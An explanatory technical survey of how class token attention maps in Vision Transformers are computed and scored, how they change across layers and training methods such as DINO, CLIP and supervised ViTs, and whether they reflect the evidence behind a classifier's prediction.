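# Class token attention in image transformers: does it show the object behind the prediction?

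## What is the class token, and how is its attention turned into a map?

An image transformer, or ViT (short for Vision Transformer), is a neural network that cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which they exchange information. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google Research introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They applied the transformer, by then the standard architecture for text, to image patches with as few changes as possible. They also kept an extra vector from text transformers, called the class token and written [CLS], which doesn't represent any patch. Most ViT classifiers compute their prediction from this vector alone, so by the last layer it must contain all the information from the picture that the prediction depends on.

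The class token takes more information from some image patches than from others. The network computes these proportions explicitly, so anyone with access to it can lay them out as an image to get a heat map. The heat map often lines up with the main object, but whether it shows why the network chose its label depends on the arithmetic behind it.

### From a photograph to 197 tokens

ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with 16-pixel patches, divides a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers. The two figures match only by coincidence; ViT-Large turns the same patch into 1,024 numbers. The network then adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector, because nothing else in the architecture indicates where the patch was in the picture. The resulting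 vectors are called patch tokens. The class token is placed in front of them, giving a sequence of 197 tokens.

The class token starts as a vector that is learned during training and is the same for every image. Any information it later holds about a particular image must come from the patch tokens through attention, the only step in which tokens exchange information.

### One layer, from the class token's side

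ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The attention step has 12 "heads" that run in parallel with separate learned weights, so different heads can draw on different parts of the picture.

Before attention comes layer normalisation, which brings the numbers in each token's vector to a common mean and spread. Each head then computes three shorter vectors, of 64 numbers each, for every token: a query, a key and a value. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, gloss them as a question, a measure of how relevant a token is to that question, and the information that the token passes on in response. Write $q$ for the class token's query, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the key and value of token $j$, where token 0 is the class token itself and tokens 1 to 196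 are the patches. The class token's attention weight on token $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m=0}^{196} \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}$$

This function, the softmax, makes all 197 weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so one patch's weight can rise only if others fall. Because the softmax uses an exponential, a patch whose scaled score is 2.3 higher than another's gets about ten times the weight. A head with no preference would give every token a weight of 1/197, or about 0.005, so a weight of 0.05 on one of these maps may look negligible but is ten times the even share.

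The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_j v_j$. The 12 heads produce 12 such vectors of 64 numbers. Joined end to end they make 768 again, and one more learned matrix mixes them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write the whole layer as

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

where $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for all 197 vectors as they enter layer $\ell$, LN is layer normalisation, MSA is the multi-head attention just described, and MLP is the feed-forward step. The additions at the end of each equation are the residual connections. Because of them, attention never replaces the class token's state. It adds something to a vector that already holds the result of all earlier layers. The feed-forward step is a small two-layer network that widens each vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers and brings it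 back to 768. It treats each token separately and moves nothing from one patch to another.

After the twelfth layer, the network normalises the class token once more and passes it to the classifier. In a fine-tuned model (one trained further on the task at hand), the classifier is a single linear layer with one output per class. The network does not use the 196 patch tokens that leave the last layer, so, as *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) points out, the training loss does not depend on them. The attention step of layer 12 is therefore the last point at which information from the patches can affect the label, which makes it a natural place to look.

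Not every image transformer has a class token. A classifier can use the average of the final patch tokens instead. Averaging performed very badly when Dosovitskiy and colleagues first tried it, but with a suitable learning rate it did about as well as a class token. The original image encoders of SigLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions, have no class token, so they have no class token map. DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, comes with a classifier that takes both the class token and the average of the patch tokens as input, as Schaffer and colleagues note. A class token map of DINOv2 can cover only one of those two inputs.

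### Drawing the map

In each head of each layer, the attention weights form a table of 197 rows and 197 columns. Each row holds the weights that one token gives to every token, including itself. A raw attention map is made from the class token's row. The first entry, which is the weight the class token gives itself, is dropped, and the remaining 196 are arranged as a 14 by 14 grid and enlarged to the size of the photograph. The plotting script that Facebook released with DINO, the label-free predecessor of DINOv2, does this for the last layer and saves one picture per head. Some networks also have register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that don't represent any patch, and their entries must be dropped too.

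A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 maps for a single photograph, so researchers have to choose which to show. They usually choose maps from the last layer. The heat maps in the original ViT paper come from attention rollout, which multiplies together the attention matrices of all layers. These are also called "attention maps", but they are not raw maps in the sense used here.

Papers also differ in how they treat the heads. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, shows the heads of the last layer separately, in different colours, and reports that they attend to different objects or parts. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) defines the attention map as the average over heads, while Dallain and colleagues take the largest value that any head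 gives to each patch. This choice can change the map considerably. Suppose one head gives a patch a weight of 0.30 and the other eleven each give it 0.005. The maximum is 0.30, but the average is just under 0.03. The patch will stand out in a map of maximums, but in a map of averages it may look unremarkable next to a patch that all heads moderately favour.

Weights this small would be nearly invisible on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so plotting code stretches each map to fill the colour range. *Rethinking the Self-Attention in Vision Transformers* has a figure with 144 average maps, one for each head of DeiT-Base (a ViT trained on labelled images), and each is rescaled this way. Brocki and colleagues also scale every heat map in their article independently. This rescaling hides the absolute size of the weights. A head whose weights run from 0.004 to 0.006 is hardly selective, but it can look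 as selective as one whose weights run from 0 to 0.3. Rescaling also hides the size of the dropped entry, which is the class token's weight on itself. If that weight is 0.9 and all 196 patches share the remaining 0.1, the map looks identical to one in which the patches share the full weight in the same proportions. A colour bar in units of attention weight would show the absolute size of the patch weights, and printing the self-weight beside the map would show how much was dropped.

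The sharpness of the outline depends partly on the grid. In a 14 by 14 grid, each cell covers 16 pixels a side, so a dog's silhouette is a handful of blocks. The per-head maps in the DINO paper look so sharp partly because they come from 480-pixel images and 8-pixel patches, which make a grid of 60 by 60, or 3,600 patches.

### From a map to a score

Saying that a map "outlines the object" calls for a number, and for that the map has to become a mask, a yes or no for each patch. Caron and colleagues sort the patches by weight and keep the heaviest ones until they hold 60% of the total. They then compare the mask with an outline that human annotators have drawn, using the intersection over union (IoU), which they call Jaccard similarity:

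$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both the mask and the object}}{\text{area in the mask, the object, or both}}$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two regions do not touch.

Suppose an image has five patches with attention weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and the object covers the first and third. The first two patches together hold 0.60 of the weight, which is enough to reach the threshold, so they form the mask. The mask and the object share one patch and together cover three, so the IoU is 1/3, even though 0.55 of the weight lies on the object. Raising the threshold to 80% would add the third patch to the mask and double the IoU to 2/3, with no change in the network or the map. An IoU score therefore means little without its threshold, and scores at different thresholds are not comparable.

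The score also depends on which attention head is reported. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) uses the same 60% rule and reports the single best head in each layer. Finding that head requires the annotated outline, so the score measures the best result available from any head in the layer. Someone looking at a new photograph without an outline would not know which head to use.

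### Finding the object and explaining the decision

A high IoU means that the map finds the object, but the classifier may not have used what the map shows. The way some of these networks learn makes this distinction unusually clear.

Supervised training uses labels or captions that people have attached to pictures. Self-supervised training uses only the pictures and sets the network a task that can be checked against them. One common task is to fill in hidden patches. DINO's task is to make two networks of identical design, a "student" and a "teacher", agree. They receive different crops of the same photograph, and the student learns to match the teacher's output, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The output comes from the class token, which Caron and colleagues call that only for consistency, since no class is involved. To classify images, they can freeze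 the finished network and train a linear classifier on top of it.

DINO's last-layer map can outline a dog before there is any classification to explain. Adding a classifier to the frozen network does not change the map, whatever the classifier's classes or accuracy. Brocki and colleagues make the general point that attention maps take no account of any signal from the classifier head. In supervised training, the labels do shape the attention weights, which makes a link between map and decision more plausible, but the classifier's own weights still do not enter the formula for $a_j$.

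Everyday descriptions of attention maps tend not to specify what makes a region important. For example, Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) write in their tutorial *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* that "the weights determine which part of the image is important". This could mean that the region contains the main object, or that the label would change without the region. Researchers who evaluate heat maps call the first property localization and the second faithfulness. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) measures them separately for maps on the same 14 by 14 grid of ViT-B/16.

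In practice, a heat map can also get better at locating the object without becoming more faithful to the prediction. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour classifier with an extra objective that rewards consistent heat maps. The share of maps whose peak fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Removal tests and similar tests, which delete or restore parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and record the prediction, showed no matching gain. One score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study used a convolutional network and a different kind of heat map (Grad-CAM), with one dataset and one random seed, so the distinction between localization and faithfulness carries over to class token attention but the figures do not.

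People who audit medical classifiers care which evidence a model uses, because it can reach the right diagnosis from the wrong evidence. Earlier work had found that, in the brain scans Akter and colleagues used, information outside the tumour is enough to predict its type. A heat map that highlights the tumour would reassure a doctor, but it would not rule out that the model relied on the wrong evidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of transformers for breast MRI, therefore calls for quantitative tests of such maps before anyone interprets them clinically.

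## How does the class token's attention change from layer to layer?

In the networks that researchers have examined most closely, the class token's attention is scattered over textures and background in the first layers, then settles on the main object before the halfway layer. Where it goes after that depends on how the network was trained. In DINO, it stays on the object through the last layer. In networks trained on labels or captions, it usually moves to a few patches, often in plain background, and the heat map no longer looks like the object.

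### The first layers

The earliest maps are poor because of how attention weights are computed. In layer 1 the class token is still a fixed learned vector, so each head uses the same query for every photograph. Each key depends on a single patch, because the patches have not exchanged information yet. A head in layer 1 can therefore favour blue patches, patches that contain an edge, or patches near the top of the picture, but it cannot favour a plain brown patch for being part of a dog.

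In *HERO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, layer by layer. In its first layers, the class token's attention was spread widely and often fell on sky, water or the edges of roads. Early attention also depends on position. *Speed-up of Vision Transformer Models by Attention-aware Token Filtering* (2025) reports that certain regions get above-average attention in SigLIP's first layer in almost every image, while in its deepest layer the favoured regions differ from image to image. SigLIP has no class token, so that measurement concerns attention in general. In DINO, Walmer and colleagues found heads in layers 1 to 3 whose average class token maps look like grids. They suspect that these heads sparsely sample the whole picture, which would be most useful in models with 8-pixel patches, where there are 784 patches to cover.

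Dallain and colleagues measured how well each layer's map finds the informative parts of a picture. They showed DINO only the regions that its own map ranked highest, adding one region of 3 by 3 patches at a time, up to ten, and recorded how often the classifier got the label right. Accuracy was lower with regions chosen by the first layer's map than with random regions, but higher with regions chosen by the second layer's map. It rose sharply after the third layer, so a map from a third of the way through the network worked nearly as well as the last layer's.

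### Six training methods compared

At the CVPR conference in 2023, Walmer and colleagues presented what was then the broadest comparison. They took six ViT-B/16 networks trained in different ways and drew the class token's attention map for every head of every layer. Each map was averaged over 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with 100 photographs from each of 50 classes.

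| Network | What it learned from | Average class token maps in the late layers | Best layer for classification (accuracy) | Best layer for matching keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised ViT | Labels | A few repeated positions | 12 (83.8%) | 9 |
| CLIP | Captions | A few repeated positions | 12 (75.8%) | 8 |
| DINO | Images alone: matching different views of a picture | Blob in the centre | 12 (76.1%) | 9 |
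| MoCo-v3 | Images alone: picking out views of the same picture | Blob in the centre | 12 (71.6%) | 9 |
| MAE | Images alone: filling in hidden patches | Varied from head to head | 12 (45.2%) | 11 |
| BEiT | Images alone: filling in hidden patches | Varied from head to head | 8 (26.8%) | 8 |

DINO and MoCo-v3 show blobs because their heads tend to follow the main object, which people usually photograph near the middle of the picture. MAE and BEiT are trained to reconstruct every part of a picture, which is probably why their heads cover more of it and differ more from each other.

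In the supervised ViT and CLIP, unlike the other models, a small group of patches at seemingly arbitrary positions receives most of the attention from the middle of the network on. Walmer and colleagues call these attention maps Sparse Repeating Patterns. The positions differ between photographs, but for a given photograph they recur across heads and layers, and the patch tokens attend to them as well. Because the heads share these positions, agreement among the twelve heads of a late layer is weak evidence that a region matters.

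An average map cannot show whether a head follows the object in a particular photograph, because a head that always attended to the centre would produce the same blob. Walmer and colleagues therefore also scored the maps against outlines of objects and their parts that people had drawn on 5,294 photographs from the PartImageNet dataset. They reported the best head's IoU in each layer under the 60% rule. In all six networks the overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6, and up to that point the self-supervised and supervised networks were fairly close. The overlap then dropped for the supervised ViT and CLIP, at the depth where the repeated positions appear. A second set of photographs, COCO, gave very similar curves.

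Because the score is that of the best head, the drop means that no head in the later layers fits the object as well as the best head did earlier. Part of the drop may occur simply because attention is concentrated on fewer patches. If ten patches hold 60% of the attention and the object covers 60 patches, the IoU cannot exceed 10/60, or 0.17, even when all ten lie on the object. A low score could therefore mean either that attention has left the object or that it has narrowed to a few points on it. The maps strongly suggest that it has left, since the repeated positions have no visible relation to the object.

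### The map gets worse while the class token gets better

Walmer and colleagues found that the class token can continue to gain information about the object after it has stopped attending to it. They took the class token's vector at the end of every layer, sorted the 5,000 vectors into 50 clusters without using the labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the 50 classes. The match kept improving with depth in every network except BEiT, whose last layers serve to reconstruct the picture. They also classified ImageNet pictures by looking up the 20 training pictures with the most similar class tokens. For the supervised ViT and CLIP, accuracy rose sharply in the last few layers, where their attention maps fit the object worst.

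The study's hypothesis is that the middle and late layers of these networks no longer parse the scene and instead form the final decision. This is consistent with the depth at which the attention changes, and with a change in what the residual connections carry at about the same depth. But these observations don't establish cause, because the study did not remove the repeated positions to see whether the decision got worse.

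The patterns are weaker in models with 32-pixel patches, which cut the picture into only 49 patches. Two supervised models of this kind show the repeated positions but keep some attention on the object. CLIP with 32-pixel patches mostly shows central blobs like DINO's, and its late maps overlap the object much better than those of other CLIP models. These models also have to reach a decision, so the need to decide cannot fully explain the patterns. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the patterns may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has fitted its training pictures too closely, because they are weaker in networks with fewer patches. That is also a guess, and a network with fewer patches differs in other ways, such as how much of the object each patch contains.

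### Two groups of maps in CLIP

Li and colleagues measured the change in CLIP by computing the cosine similarity between the class token's attention maps for every pair of layers. The similarity is 1 when two maps have the same proportions and 0 when no patch gets attention in both. The maps fell into two groups. In the 24-layer model, maps from layers 1 to 12 resembled each other, and so did maps from layers 13 to 24, but maps from different groups were much less alike. In the 12-layer model, the split came after layer 6, so in both models the maps change abruptly about halfway through the layers.

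In the maps for two photographs, attention was scattered in the first layers, gathered on the main objects, then began to spread out again towards the midpoint. Just past the midpoint, it switched to a small set of background patches and stayed concentrated there, spreading only slightly in the final layers. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) examines the same depth more closely in a 24-layer CLIP model. In one image, a few tokens have abnormally large values in layers 9 and 10, and in layers 11 to 13 they draw a large share of the attention from all tokens.

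To find the layers that best fit the object, Li and colleagues took the 50 patches with the most attention in each of the first 12 layers and compared them with the outlines in DUTS, a dataset for detecting the most prominent object in a picture. Layers 6 to 10 scored clearly highest. The scores can't be compared with those of the earlier study, which used the 60% rule instead of a fixed number of patches. Fifty patches are under 9% of the 576 in this model, so an object that fills 30% of the picture can never score above about 0.29. This limit is the same for every layer, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Relative to the depth of the network, the ranking also agrees well with the plateau at layers 3 to 6 of 12 in the earlier study.

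The best layer still varied between pictures. Layer 4 already covered the main objects well in a photograph of a ship, while layer 9 gave the most complete coverage in a cluttered street scene.

The background patches that take over after the midpoint are informative. Li and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that receives its pictures through CLIP, on only a tenth of the patch tokens, keeping either those with the most class token attention in layers 4 to 8 or those with the most in layers 12 to 23. GPT-4o then graded the resulting captions from 1 to 5. Captions from the early selection scored 3.6 for getting objects right, against 1.9 for the late selection, but the late selection scored higher on the scene as a whole. One language model did all the grading, so the exact scores deserve little weight. Still, given this pattern, a bright patch of sky in a late map may mean that the class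 token is collecting information about the whole scene from the token at that position, and not that the sky itself affected the prediction.

The change does not happen at the midpoint in every model. In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) mapped the class token's attention in all 12 layers of DeiT-Tiny, a small supervised ViT, for a photograph of a polecat. They describe noise in the early layers, a focus on the animal in the middle layers, and a drift towards parts of the background only in the final layers. The order is the same as in CLIP, but the evidence is one photograph, with attention averaged over all heads.

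### Layer normalisation separates the class token from the patches

The class token and the patch tokens pass through the same layers with the same learned weights, although they do different jobs. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, studied how a network handles this by measuring the cosine similarity between the class token and the patch tokens at several points inside each layer of DINOv2, averaged over 1,000 images. As expected, attention made the two kinds of token more alike, because it mixes them. The layer normalisation just before attention lowered their similarity to about zero.

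They found the same separation in DeiT-III, a supervised network, and in versions of DINOv2 that use register tokens or a learned bias in the attention step to remedy high-norm tokens. In DeiT-III and plain DINOv2, the similarity became negative. The patch tokens stayed similar to each other.

After bringing a vector's numbers to a common mean and spread, layer normalisation multiplies the number at each position by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. This can make the class token less similar to the patch tokens. Suppose the class token is (2, 2, 0) and a patch token is (2, 0, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, all of it due to the first number. If the learned factor shrinks that number to a tenth and the others stay the same, the similarity falls to 0.01. Marouani and colleagues found that in real vectors, some positions hold large numbers only in the class token or only in the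 patches, and the two kinds of token share fewer large positions in deeper layers. The separation was strongest in the first layers and near the end. They suggest that it matters early because the class token starts as a learned vector quite unlike any patch, and late because the tokens are close to the outputs on which training acts.

A patch's attention weight depends on how a head's learned matrices match the class token's vector with the patch's vector. The class token resembles hardly any patch by the time the head computes its query and keys, so bright patches in the heat map are not the ones that resemble it.

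Marouani and colleagues then gave the two kinds of token separate weights in some layers, so that the network would not have to separate them by itself. They tested this on a 24-layer DINOv2 with the attention bias:

| Separate weights for class and patch tokens | Extra parameters | Classification accuracy | Segmentation (average IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4% | 64.5 |
| All normalisation layers | 0.05% | 85.1% | 65.6 |
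| Query, key and value matrices in the first third of the layers | – | 85.4% | 64.7 |
| Both | 8% | 85.2% | 66.6 |

Segmentation here means labelling every part of a picture from its patch tokens. Separate normalisation accounts for about half of the gain and adds almost no overhead, while separate query, key and value matrices help little without it. Separating whole layers in the first half of the network, as well as the normalisation, gave a segmentation score of 65.7, but doing so in the second half gave no gain over the unmodified network. The benefit carried over to a 12-layer DeiT-III but not to a 24-layer one, whose segmentation scores fell late in training anyway. All these gains concern the information in the patch tokens, so they don't show that the class token's map would fit the object any better.

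### Why the last layer became the default

Researchers usually show the last layer's attention, even though an earlier layer often fits the object better. Im and colleagues, who work on sending images over networks, say earlier work in their field used the last layer for simplicity, since it takes one matrix and no choice of layer. A better reason is that the last layer comes directly before the classifier. Im and colleagues combine several layers to choose which patches to send, and they included layer 12, the last, for this reason even though its attention drifts to the background. DINO must also have encouraged the habit, because its last-layer maps follow objects closely and made the choice look safe.

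The last layer is also a reasonable choice for some practical purposes, since an attention map can evidently help pick tokens without outlining anything. Li and colleagues used class token attention to decide which patch tokens a chatbot should keep. On GQA, a test of questions about pictures, the score was 61.8 when they used the last layer alone, 60.9 with the first layer alone, and 62.0 with middle layers for close-up tiles and a late layer for the overview.

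A map that locates the object better can also be a worse guide to which patches a classifier needs. Im and colleagues point to earlier work on attention rollout, which combines all layers and mostly highlights the main object. When the researchers sent only the patches that rollout ranked highest to a second classifier, accuracy was lower than when they used the last layer's ranking, except when they sent very few patches.

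A single layer's map therefore shows only which positions the class token read from in that layer. If the last map of a supervised ViT misses the dog, the class token may have taken in the dog's features six layers earlier and kept them. A layer 5 map that outlines the dog shows that the network could distinguish it from the background at that depth, but seven more layers follow before the label is predicted. Even the argument for the last layer based on its position has exceptions. The DINO classifier that Dallain and colleagues used takes the class token from each of the last four layers as input, so the last map shows the final attention step for only one of its four inputs.

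Attention maps from a middle layer outline objects better, but the choice of layer can mislead. If someone picks the best-fitting layer separately for each photograph, they have used the object to select the map, so the map will tend to outline the object whether the prediction was right or wrong. Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing layers 6 to 10 with one dataset and then using the same layers for every picture in their tests.

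## Does the map outline the object?

DINO's class token maps roughly outline the object, and this observation made such maps famous. Caron and colleagues opened their paper with last-layer maps in which the attention heads trace objects, although the network had learned from photographs without labels or outlines. A ViT trained on labels produced much poorer outlines when tested the same way. Later studies narrowed the gap by changing the architecture, and researchers argued in 2026 that even DINO's maps include background and miss parts of objects.

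### DINO's score on PASCAL VOC

Caron and colleagues made masks from the last-layer maps for the validation photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have marked objects of 20 kinds. They scored the masks by their IoU with the marked objects, on a scale from 0 to 100. A small ViT with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9 after DINO training and 27.3 after training on labels. With 8-pixel patches, the scores were 44.7 and 23.7.

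The same network with random weights scored 22.0, even though it has learned nothing about objects, because a large mask overlaps a large object by chance. For example, if the object fills a quarter of the picture, a mask of 60% of the patches picked at random has an IoU of about 0.21. The network trained on labels beats the random network by only 5 points, or by 2 points with the smaller patches, while DINO beats the random network by 23 or 24.

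Even so, 45.9 is far from a clean outline. In a typical photograph, the mask and the object overlap on less than half of the total area they cover.

It is unclear which threshold produced these scores. Caron and colleagues report the same scores in the main text and an appendix, but give the threshold as 60% of the attention in the first and 80% in the second, so one of the figures is presumably a mistake. Later studies used one or the other, so their scores can't be compared directly.

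The choice of head matters too. A small ViT has six heads per layer, and Caron and colleagues show the best one for each network. They don't say whether they used the same head for all photographs or picked the best one for each photograph, which can make a large difference to the average score. Suppose that each head's score on a photograph is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 40, independently of the other heads. Using the same head throughout then gives an average of 20 over the dataset, while picking the best of the six for each photograph gives about 34.

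Picking heads probably helps DINO more than a supervised ViT, because DINO's six heads follow different objects, while the late heads of supervised ViTs tend to attend to the same few patches. But DINO still scored higher when nobody picked a head. In *Skip-Attention*, Venkataramanan, Ghodrati and colleagues (2023) averaged the heads before making the mask. Their small DINO network scored 45.3, and their ViT of the same size trained on labels scored 29.0.

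### Why label training gives poorer outlines

One explanation is that labels provide too little information. Caron and colleagues argue that a label often reduces everything in a picture to a single concept from a list of a few thousand. A network can learn to tell a beagle from a bus without learning the beagle's outline.

The outlines hardly depend on DINO's small crops and don't depend on its averaged teacher, though another explanation credits such details of its training. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, a survey of the method, stresses that the student network processes small crops as well as large ones, while the teacher processes only large ones. From a crop of an ear, the student may have to match an output that the teacher computed from most of the dog, which may help it learn to link parts to wholes. But when Caron and colleagues left out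 the small crops, DINO's score fell only from 45.9 to 45.1. They also tested three other self-supervised methods: MoCo-v2 scored 46.3, BYOL scored 47.8, and SwAV, which has no averaged teacher, scored 46.8.

All four methods train the network to produce matching outputs for different views of the same photograph. Random crops of a photograph often all contain its main object, so attending to that object is probably a good way to match them.

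The architecture was the same in all these comparisons. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, kept the labels and changed the network instead. In their network, called CRATE, each head computes queries, keys and values with one shared matrix, $U$, where an ordinary head has three. If $z_0$ is the class token's vector and $z_j$ is the vector of patch $j$, the attention weight is

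$$a_j \propto \exp\big((U^\top z_0)\cdot(U^\top z_j)\big)$$

The class token therefore attends to the patches that resemble it after both vectors have passed through $U$. An ordinary ViT need not work this way. CRATE also has a different feed-forward step, which pushes many of the numbers in each vector to zero. Yu and colleagues derived both steps from one objective, which favors compact descriptions of the tokens using a few low-dimensional subspaces, one per head.

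Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and ordinary ViTs on the same labelled data, with the same optimiser and number of steps, and scored the best head of each. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the small CRATE scored 23.9, the small ViT 14.1, and a small ViT trained with DINO 27.0. CRATE thus closed about three quarters of the gap between the two ViTs without self-supervised training. In the larger "Base" size, it closed just over half. Yu and colleagues consider the shared matrix crucial to this result. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), a longer account of the design, also reports that CRATE beats an ordinary ViT at detecting objects when both learn from labels.

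Ordinary supervised ViTs outline objects fairly well in their middle layers but lose the outline later, so Yu and colleagues' description of CRATE as the first supervised vision model in which segmentation emerges needs qualifying. CRATE still has the outline near the end of the network, since the maps they display come from its second-to-last layer.

Skip-Attention improved the outlines as a side effect. Venkataramanan and colleagues wanted a faster network, and they noticed that the class token's maps in a very small ViT are very similar from layer 3 to layer 10. They replaced the attention step in layers 3 to 8 with an operation that needs less computation. It takes the output of the previous attention step and mixes each patch with its neighbours in a 5 by 5 window. The class token bypasses this mixing, so it takes in nothing new from the patches in those six layers. They then trained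 the network from scratch on labels.

The score rose from 32.2 to 38.0 in the Tiny size, from 29.0 to 34.0 in the Small size and from 33.6 to 36.8 in the Base size. The reason is unclear. Venkataramanan and colleagues suggest that the operation that takes less computation acts as a regulariser, limiting how closely the network can fit its training pictures. It may also matter that the class token can't collect the object's features in the middle of the network and still has to do so in the last four layers. Under DINO training, the changed network scored 44.7, slightly below the ordinary ViT's 45.3.

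| Study and network size | Ordinary ViT, labels | Changed network, labels | Ordinary ViT, DINO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caron and colleagues, Small, 16-pixel patches | 27.3 | – | 45.9 |
| Caron and colleagues, Small, 8-pixel patches | 23.7 | – | 44.7 |
| Yu and colleagues, Small, 8-pixel patches | 14.1 | 23.9 (CRATE) | 27.0 |
| Yu and colleagues, Base, 8-pixel patches | 19.2 | 23.6 (CRATE) | 27.3 |
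| Venkataramanan and colleagues, Small, 16-pixel patches | 29.0 | 34.0 (Skip-Attention) | 45.3 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. DINO with 8-pixel patches gets 44.7 in one study and 27.0 in another on the same collection of photographs, so the scoring procedures must differ. The ranking is the same in every row. Training on labels doesn't rule out a good outline, but no modified network trained on labels matches an ordinary ViT trained with DINO.

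A network can separate an object from its surroundings even when its class token map outlines the object poorly. Caron and colleagues tested the patch tokens by following objects through the DAVIS 2017 videos, matching each patch to the most similar patches in earlier frames with no further training. The small ViT with 8-pixel patches scored 66.0 out of 100 after supervised training and 69.9 after DINO training. Its class token maps had scored 23.7 and 44.7. The supervised network's patch tokens distinguish objects almost as well as DINO's, but its class token doesn't spread its attention over the object.

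### Background and missing parts in DINO's maps

Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that the class token is the wrong place to look for objects, even in DINO. The token's training goal concerns the whole image, so it also has to collect texture and context. As a result, its maps sometimes leave objects out and contain what they call spurious activations, which are bright patches that don't belong to any object. They don't count these errors, but DINO's score of 45.9 is low enough that there could be many.

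The information about objects, they argue, is easier to find in the relations between patches. Two patches of the same dog should resemble each other more than either resembles the lawn. Their method, Object-DINO, uses this to find the heads that separate objects from background, without training or labels:

1. For every head in every layer, take the queries of all patches, scale each to length 1, and compute the dot product of every pair. Do the same with the keys and with the values. This gives three tables of similarities per head, and the class token plays no part in them.
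2. Divide the similarities by 60 and apply a softmax to each row. With such a large divisor, the highest weight in a row is at most about 3% above the lowest, so the softmax barely alters the pattern.
3. Average the three tables. Each head now has one table, which shows which patches it treats as alike.
4. Write each table out as a long list of numbers and sort the heads into five groups with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar lists.
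5. Keep the group that contains the most last-layer heads, together with all its members from other layers.
6. Combine the tables of the heads in that group into one map of the object.

Rawlekar and colleagues ran this on 4,000 photographs from COCO and counted how often each head was chosen. Four of the 12 heads in the last layer were seldom chosen. In an example from DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINOv2, two of these four miss parts of a man and the other two include much of the background. Many heads from the three layers just before the last (layers 8 to 10, counting from 0) were chosen regularly.

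In a larger DINO model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the most active heads were concentrated closer to the end, with ten in the last layer, five in the second-to-last and one in the third-to-last. But the method favours late layers by design, because step 5 picks the group with the most heads from the last layer.

The same step makes the count of four bad heads less certain. Object-DINO assumes that most last-layer heads follow objects and treats the ones outside the largest group as exceptions, without comparing any head with annotated outlines. The number of groups is also somewhat arbitrary, since the cluster-quality measure Rawlekar and colleagues used to choose it hardly varied between three and ten groups. A head whose patches group neatly by object can still have a poor class token map, because the class token has its own query. The four heads may therefore make a class token map worse,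 but nobody has shown that dropping them would improve it.

### Finding objects with DINOv2 and DINOv3

Rawlekar and colleagues tested whether the chosen heads help find objects. They started from TokenCut, which links patches by the similarity of their keys in the last layer, then splits them into two groups with as little similarity between the groups as possible. TokenCut treats one group as the object and draws a box around it. Object-DINO replaces the similarities with those from its chosen heads.

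The score is CorLoc (correct localization), the percentage of photographs in which the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with at least one box that people have drawn around an object. A predicted box that covers exactly half of the dog's box and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, so it fails.

| Network | Heads used | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | All in the last layer (TokenCut) | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
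| DINOv2 | Chosen, from all layers | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3 | All in the last layer (TokenCut) | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3 | Chosen, from the last layer only | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| DINOv3 | Chosen, from all layers | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The gains range from 3.6 to 12.4 points. In DINOv3, choosing among the last-layer heads accounts for at most 1.5 points, and some of that may come from using queries and values alongside the keys. Heads from earlier layers add another 2.9 to 4.6 points. So the last layer is weak mainly because it lacks information that earlier layers have, and less because of its few bad heads.

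TokenCut already ignores the class token, so these are not gains over a class token map. Rawlekar and colleagues did not score the class token maps of DINOv2 or DINOv3. Caution still seems warranted with the newer networks, because even with the chosen heads the box is right in at most 36% of photographs. DINOv2 has the lowest scores, possibly because of its high-norm tokens in plain background.

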